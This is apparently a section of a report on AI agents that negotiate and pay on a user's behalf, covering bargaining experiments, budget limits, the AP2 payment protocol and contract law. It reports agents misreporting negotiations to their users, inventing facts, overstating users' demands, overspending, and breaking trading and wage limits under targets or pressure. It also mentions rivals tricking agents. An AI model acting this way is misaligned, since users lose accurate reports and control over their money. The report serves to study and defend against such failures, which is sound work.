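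### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

A principal who can't forecast an agent's behavior could keep the final decision and let the agent propose deals. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much people give up this way, with 243 people in 81 groups of three. Each player had colored chips with private values. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green, and the others accepted or declined. After nine turns, the researchers divided each group's total gain by the largest gain possible.

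Each group played three games in random order, each with a different kind of AI help. The adviser suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players decided every turn whether to use the help.

| Help available | Change in group score | Proposals made with AI | Preferred for future games |
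|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.006 | 55% | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 43% | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 49% | 19% |

The remaining 21 percent wanted no AI. The changes are relative to groups without AI in an earlier experiment, which scored 0.537. Only the delegate's gain was significant before correcting for the three kinds of help tested (p = 0.033), and it was not significant afterward (p = 0.10).

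The simulations give another reason to doubt the size of that gain. Groups of only AI agents scored 0.595 in simulation, 0.058 more than people. Players with access to the delegate used it for less than half of their proposals, yet their groups apparently gained 0.084. Luck could easily explain the difference, though mixing people and agents might work better than using agents alone.

Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter" for the poor results with the adviser and the coach. Players ignored the coach, keeping their original decision to accept or decline a trade 96 percent of the time. The filter explains the adviser's results less well, because players who asked it for a proposal submitted 71 percent of its suggestions unchanged, and their edits made the trades only slightly smaller on average.

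Accepted trades that began with the adviser created a joint gain of 3.20, nearly the same as the delegate's 3.29. The gap was larger in trades that players proposed without any help, which created 2.68 in games with the adviser and 3.11 in games with the delegate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's bolder offers improved the other trades in those games. They also concede that better bargainers may have chosen to trade without help when a delegate was the only help available.

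The model also took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to answer. This left people less time to consider the adviser's suggestion, but it didn't matter to those who let the delegate move for them. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that keeping the right to approve each move lowers the gains when a person has an hour to decide.

The preference for the adviser is easy to defend. The researchers deliberately didn't tell players that the AI was better than people at this game, so players could not forecast well what it would do. With the adviser, they could reject any trade that looked bad, and many who preferred it said they liked having control.

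### What approval can catch

In Project Deal, Claude bought one participant a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Claude had guessed his taste very well from a short interview but apparently didn't know he had that snowboard. If it had asked him before closing the deal, he could have said no.

Approval is good at catching this kind of mistake because the owner knows something the agent doesn't. It would also catch a buyer agent that ignored its budget, a risk that *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) identifies. But the owners in Project Deal rated Haiku's deals as fair, so they would probably have approved them. An owner needs a comparison, such as two other quotes, to notice that an ordinary deal is poorly priced.

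*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents whose users take part throughout a negotiation with agents that get the same preferences in writing and are left alone. In the first case, the agent talks with its user before negotiating, can ask questions along the way, and needs the user's consent to close a deal. The researchers ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, and another language model played the user.

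The involved user's side earned 13.7 percent more on average. When the user took part only in the opening conversation, the gain was 7 percent. When the user answered every question with a reply such as "I'll leave it to you", there was no gain. A firm could therefore get about half the benefit by having its agent ask questions before the negotiation starts, without keeping anyone available overnight.

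The type of game may explain why this result differs from the chip game, where advice that people could overrule brought almost no gain. Pan and colleagues measured what one side won, and the largest gains came from haggling over a single price and splitting $100, where a better deal for one side is worse for the other. The user's involvement made no significant difference in two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where both sides can gain by finding the right trade. The chip game is closer to those two. Pan and colleagues' simulated users also had clear preferences and never got tired, unlike a purchasing manager with 40 deals to approve.

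Pan and colleagues also found that the agents misreported the negotiation to their users in about 13 percent of runs, as judged by a language model. One agent urged its user to accept an offer, claiming the seller would not go lower, though the seller had never said so. Another told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's offer instead, and blamed "the system". The rate ranged from 1.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Misreporting didn't bring the agents better deals.

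The users couldn't see the messages between the two agents, so they had to rely on their own agent's account. A firm should avoid that arrangement. The software that asks a manager for approval should copy the price and terms directly from the other side's offer and show the agent's summary separately.

The agents also turned preferences into demands, in 17 percent of runs with an involved user and 3 percent of runs without one. One user described a price as a strong target, not a hard minimum, but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". If the talks then break down, the user might refuse to approve an outcome they never asked for, but the other side may already have left.

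Zhu and colleagues propose a veto window, in which the agent's deal goes through unless the user stops it within a set time. They haven't tested it. The important choice for the packaging firm is what happens if nobody responds. If the deal goes through at 3 a.m. while the manager is asleep, the window gives no protection. If the deal lapses, the firm avoids a bad purchase but may lose the pulp. The firm could let small orders go through and large ones lapse, provided the mill agrees to hold its offer until morning.

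### Forecasting one's own agent

The car experiment suggests that a firm can partly forecast its agent's results by watching it negotiate. If the people who wrote the prompts account for 73 percent of the variation, some prompts do consistently better than others, and a prompt's average over many opponents is informative. However, according to eLLMo, this figure combines the buyer's prompt writer and the seller's. If each contributes half, knowing the average for its own prompt removes about 36 percent of the variance for the firm. The typical forecasting error is proportional to the square root of the remaining variance, so it falls by only a fifth. Knowing the other side's average as well would cut the original error roughly in half, but the mill is unlikely to share it.

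Testing also doesn't guarantee a good prompt. The car traders could run as many trials as they wanted, and their results still varied widely. Imas and colleagues use the term "specification hazard" for the danger that a prompt leaves gaps, which the agent fills according to objectives nobody can inspect. Trials can easily miss such a gap. A firm that tested its shopping agent on bikes and books would not discover that it might buy a second snowboard.

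Anthropic's agents filled another gap with invented facts. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, an agent wrote that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. The visit went ahead and the invention did no harm, but the same habit could do harm in a contract negotiation, where the other side might rely on a false statement.

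### What volunteers cannot show

Self-selection matters less for some of Anthropic's results than for others. The company assigned its models at random, so the results are good evidence that Opus had an advantage over Haiku for these people and these goods. The survey finding that 46 percent of participants would pay for such a service is hard to generalize, because they worked for the company that makes Claude, had volunteered to let it trade for them, and had received $100 to spend.

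Zhu and colleagues recruited participants from an online platform, including people who distrust AI. They started with 324 and kept only the groups in which all three members finished. The players were strangers who used false names and would never trade again. A small, even trade may be a poor move in that setting but may make sense with a supplier the firm has used for ten years, because it builds goodwill that the score doesn't include.

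Neither sample is suitable for estimating rare disasters. Even if all 186 deals in Anthropic's main market had gone well, the true rate of serious failures could be as high as 1.6 percent. The participants also had little to lose. Anthropic didn't make its market especially competitive, and it warns that in commercial markets other parties may trick agents into revealing information or taking actions their owners don't want. A market where colleagues sell each other plush toys gives little idea of how often such tricks would succeed.

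## Price limits in the prompt and in the payment authorization

The simplest instruction for a buying agent is never to pay more than a stated price, such as £95,000 for the pulp. The theory of caps helps a firm choose the limit, but the guarantee holds only if something stops the agent from exceeding that limit.

### Agents that went over budget

*The Automated but Risky Game* was an early attempt to measure how well agents keep to a limit. Nine language models bargained with one another over the prices of 50 real products (electronic devices, vehicles and real estate). Both agents knew the retail price, and the seller's agent also had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent bargained for each product with five different budgets: 20 percent above retail, retail, halfway between retail and wholesale, wholesale, and 20 percent below wholesale. It had instructions in its prompt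 to accept a deal only if it was within the budget and otherwise to reject the offer.

| Buyer's model | Out-of-budget rate | Sometimes paid more than retail when the budget allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | No |
| o3 | 2.7% | No |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | No |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | Yes |
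| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | Yes |

All the breaches came with the three budgets below the retail price, so the rates there were higher than these averages. With a budget below the wholesale cost, the agent should normally have walked away. Some models overspent instead. Others, especially Qwen2.5-7B, kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until the talks hit the limit of 30 rounds. An agent stuck this way stays within its budget but may miss the chance to buy elsewhere.

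### Limits the agent has to work out

All of those models are now old. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tests newer ones with a harder limit, which they had to calculate. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity of goods and a total payment, with instructions in their prompts to reject any contract that would lose them money. The seller only had to check that the payment covered its cost of 30 per unit. The buyer could resell at 60 per unit but didn't know exactly how many units its customers would want.

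Suppose the buyer expects demand of 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and pays 2,300 for 40 units. On average, it will sell only about 36 at 60 each, for about 2,160. It earns nothing on unsold units, so it loses about 140 on average. The payment looks profitable only if one assumes that all 40 units will sell, for 2,400.

When each model bargained with a copy of itself, one side accepted a losing contract in 36 percent of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's. These were the only two models in the study without step-by-step reasoning. The rate averaged 0.6 percent for the three mid-tier models and was zero for the three strongest, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. In about four fifths of the failures, a buyer agreed to pay more than the goods would bring in. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* doesn't establish whether the models miscalculated or ignored the instruction,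 but the principal loses the same amount either way. A firm that uses a weaker model should have ordinary software check the profit before the agent can accept a contract.

The study also compares the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which describes how two fully rational bargainers would play if each drew the right conclusions from the other's offers. Such bargainers would agree after 1.25 rounds on average, while the models took about three. The strongest models took longest because they tried more proposals. If waiting is free, the strongest models achieved 98.9 percent of the possible joint gain. With the waiting costs written into the prompts, the models as a group achieved 66 percent, compared with 96 percent in the equilibrium. Two programs can exchange offers in seconds, so this loss matters to a firm mainly if a person has to approve each offer.

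Respecting the limit was a poor predictor of who got the better deal. When the three strongest models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer took 38 percent of the gain with GPT-5.2, 54 percent with Gemini 3 Pro and 91 percent with Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max's figure seems to result more from weak selling than from strong buying, since it kept only 27 percent of the gain when it sold to the other two. Gemini 3 Pro did best against other companies' models, taking 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller.

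### A target that the limit makes impossible

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 cases in which the agent acts through software, for example by placing a trade or setting a wage. Some cases have numerical limits, such as a cap on the share of a fund that may go into one risky asset (a position limit), a minimum wage, or a ceiling on delivery fees. In each of these, the agent must respect the limit while pursuing a goal that gives it a reason to break it, though none of the limits is a shopping budget.

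In each case, the pressure to break a rule came from a performance target alone, a user who asked for the violation outright, or someone else, such as a manager or client, who pushed for it. Across all the cases, which also covered deception, discrimination and privacy, violation rates ranged from 10 to 30 percent with only a target, 8 to 43 percent when the user asked, and 8 to 48 percent when someone else pushed.

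The averages do not show the large differences between limits. The last column of the table comes from a longer test, in which the return target rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve.

| Model | Position limit, target only | Position limit, user asks | Minimum wage, target only | Minimum wage, user asks | Position limit, impossible target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |
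| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 57% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 0% | 2% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 0% | 7% | 82% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 0% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 0% | 25% | 100% | 100% |

Ling and colleagues emphasize the position limit, which every model kept when the user asked it to break the rule, though several broke it unprompted. The minimum wage shows the reverse. A firm therefore can't test a limit just by asking its agent to exceed it. It also has to give the agent a demanding goal and watch what it does. (The rates leave out cases where the model took no action. GLM-5 took none in 71 percent of the cases where the user asked it to underpay, and its rate drops from 57 to 17 percent if those count as compliance.)

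In the longer test, each agent made decisions over 30 periods and remembered earlier ones. All eight kept to the position limit for the first ten periods. Then the target rose, and most of them, including GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, began breaking the limit almost every time. Those two had rarely broken it in single cases. In matching runs where the target stayed the same, no model broke the limit.

The packaging firm would create the same conflict by telling its agent to secure pulp by morning for no more than £80,000 when no mill will sell below £90,000. The firm should tell the agent that the limit comes first and that reporting "no deal" is acceptable. It also can't count on a gradual rise in violations as a warning, because most of these models switched abruptly.

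### A written limit is a request

A language model reads the price limit in the same text as its goal and the mill's messages, and all of them affect its reply. Training makes it likely to obey the limit, but unless the firm adds a separate check, nothing compares the price in the reply with the limit before the reply is sent. A bank that declines every payment above £95,000 checks the amount in code, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the mill's agent was.

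An agent can also stay within the limit and still waste money. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, GPT-4o-mini went over budget least often, but it was one of the four models that sometimes paid more than the retail price when they had a large budget. In many of the overpriced deals that the researchers read, the seller had asked early on how much the buyer could spend. The buyer's agent answered, despite an instruction not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The seller then aimed for that figure, and the buyer accepted without objecting.

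Even an agent that keeps the limit secret may stop bargaining once the price falls below it. The average discount shrank as budgets grew, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the most and least successful budget levels. Part of this gap arises because a buyer with a budget below retail can only make a permitted deal at a discount. The overpriced deals are better evidence that agents can treat a generous limit as a target.

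A firm can reduce this danger by keeping its true limit out of the prompt, so that the agent can't reveal it. For example, the firm could give the agent a target of £75,000 and tell it to call a manager if the price exceeds £85,000, while the bank blocks any payment above £95,000.

### What the user signs

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for enforcing limits when an agent pays. Google developed it and donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, a nonprofit industry group. The new version also supports purchases made while the user is absent, according to *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026). A FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is now using AP2 as a starting point for the alliance's own specifications.

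The main specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires every check to run in deterministic code, meaning ordinary software that doesn't leave the decision to a language model. If the user will be absent, a purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent drafts two documents called open mandates. The checkout mandate lists what it may buy and from whom, and the payment mandate limits how it may pay.
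2. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows both to the user, who approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. The signed mandates work only with that agent's digital key.
3. The agent shops, and the merchant signs the final cart.
4. The agent fills in the exact purchase and payment, which turns the open mandates into closed ones, and signs them with its key.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the card or other means of payment, compares the payment with the user's limits. If it passes, the provider issues a payment token.
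6. The merchant compares the cart with the permitted items and merchants, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart.

A user who stays online instead sees the final cart and price and signs for that exact purchase.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the spending limits a user can set: a maximum for each payment, a total budget for repeated payments, how often the agent may pay, whom it may pay, with which cards, and on which dates. The limits in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* cover only merchants, items and quantities, so the price cap must go in the Payment Mandate. In the worked example, the user allows up to $200 for one pair of sneakers from one shop, and the permission expires after an hour. The agent buys the sneakers for $199.

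If the price had been $201, the credential provider would have refused to issue a token and sent back a signed error. AP2's *Agent Authorization* defines some errors as final. Others let the purchase continue if the user approves it directly, and AP2's *Flow Examples* describes how a merchant or credential provider can bring an absent user back to approve the exact cart. If the software doing the check doesn't recognize one of the limits, it must treat that limit as violated. This is a sensible default because an unrecognized limit then blocks the payment.

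### What the payment check misses

The $199 purchase would pass the check even if another shop sold the same sneakers for $150, because the check enforces a ceiling and does not measure how well the agent bargained. Because the agent drafts the mandates, it knows the ceiling and could reveal it. A firm that wants to hide its true limit from the agent has to set that limit separately, with its bank.

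The agent could also draft the wrong limit. If it misunderstands the task and writes $2,000 instead of $200, only the user can catch the error, by reading the screen. Confusing dollars with cents could also produce the wrong limit, even if the agent understands the task. AP2 defines the maximum for one payment as a whole number of cents. Its complete example correctly gives $200 as 20000, but a shorter example gives the maximum as 100.50. Before relying on a cap, a firm should try a purchase just above it and confirm that the payment fails.

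A total budget is harder to enforce than a limit on each payment, because someone has to add up the earlier payments. If a user allows two cards from different providers, each provider might see only its own share of the spending, and the agent could exceed the total without either one noticing. Allowing only one card avoids this.

The protection also requires support from the companies involved. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related standard for online shopping, mandates apply only if both the merchant and the agent's platform have announced support for them. An agent that also has an ordinary card number could pay elsewhere without a mandate, so the firm should not give the agent a card number.

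If a purchase is disputed, the signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user approved. AP2 leaves the rules for settling the dispute to others. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for the companies involved in a card payment to look up what a consumer authorized an agent to do.

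### When the agent's deal binds the firm

A payment limit stops money from leaving the account, but the agent may already have made a contract. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every state except New York has adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) also protects such contracts, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

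England has no equivalent statute. Its courts generally ask what a party's words and conduct would mean to a reasonable person. In 2021 the Law Commission advised the government that existing law could accommodate smart legal contracts, in which computer programs carry out some or all of the terms.

The private limit may not protect the firm. In the English case *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893), the owners of a beerhouse had forbidden its manager to buy cigars on credit. He bought some anyway, and the court made the owners pay the supplier because buying cigars was within the usual authority of such a manager. Lawyers have long criticized the decision because the supplier didn't know that the manager was working for anyone. Under the more widely accepted rule, set out in *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a principal is bound if it led the other side to believe the agent had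 authority, unless the other side knew about the limit.

These cases concern human agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. On that view, an agent that agrees to pay £115,000 has no authority of its own to exceed, and the firm has in effect made the offer itself. Chopra and White (2011), in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argue that agency law should apply to software. A firm could then escape a deal if the other side knew, or should have known, that the agent was exceeding its authority.

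A firm might instead argue that the deal was a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. The majority asked what the person who wrote the program that profited had known or believed, found no knowledge of a mistake, and upheld the contracts. That test is harder to apply to a language model than to a program whose author chose its prices, because nobody decides beforehand what the model will offer.

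The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law proposed a more direct test in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). Under one provision, a party can't rely on an action by another party's automated system if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and the party relying on it knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The model law applies only in countries that enact it. Even there, a price of £115,000 for pulp worth £100,000 might not be unusual enough to alert the mill.

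Telling the mill about the limit would help the firm in court but weaken it in the negotiation. In England, the firm can avoid this problem by stating from the start that its agent negotiates "subject to contract", a standard phrase that normally keeps talks from becoming binding until both sides sign. The firm's own software can then send a confirmation only if the price is within the hidden limit. The firm can lose this protection if it acts as though the deal were already binding. In *RTS Flexible Systems v Müller* (2010), the UK Supreme Court found that two companies had waived a similar condition by going ahead with the work.

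### Who pays for a bad deal

Suppose the agent makes a binding promise to pay £115,000 and the bank blocks the payment. Under the UK's Sale of Goods Act 1979, a seller can claim damages from a buyer that wrongly refuses the goods. If there is a market for the goods, the damages are usually the contract price minus the market price. If similar pulp sells for £80,000, the firm could owe the mill £35,000 even though its payment limit worked.

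An employee who ignored a spending limit might have to compensate the firm, but an AI agent has no money. The firm can recover its loss from the agent's vendor only if their contract or the law allows it, and such vendors' guarantees often cover no more than the vendor's fee.

A company can also owe money for something its agent merely said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812 after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about claiming a discount for bereaved travelers. In a decision that doesn't bind other courts, the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information.

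In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, unless the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. For debit cards and bank transfers, the official commentary on Regulation E is stricter on consumers. A consumer who gives someone a card and permission to use it is fully liable for what that person spends, even beyond the agreed amount, until the consumer tells the bank that the permission has ended.

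Both rules were written for people, and it is unclear how they apply to software. A signed mandate with a $200 cap would help a consumer show that a $900 charge was never authorized. A consumer who typed the same cap into a chat window and handed over the card number would have a much weaker case.
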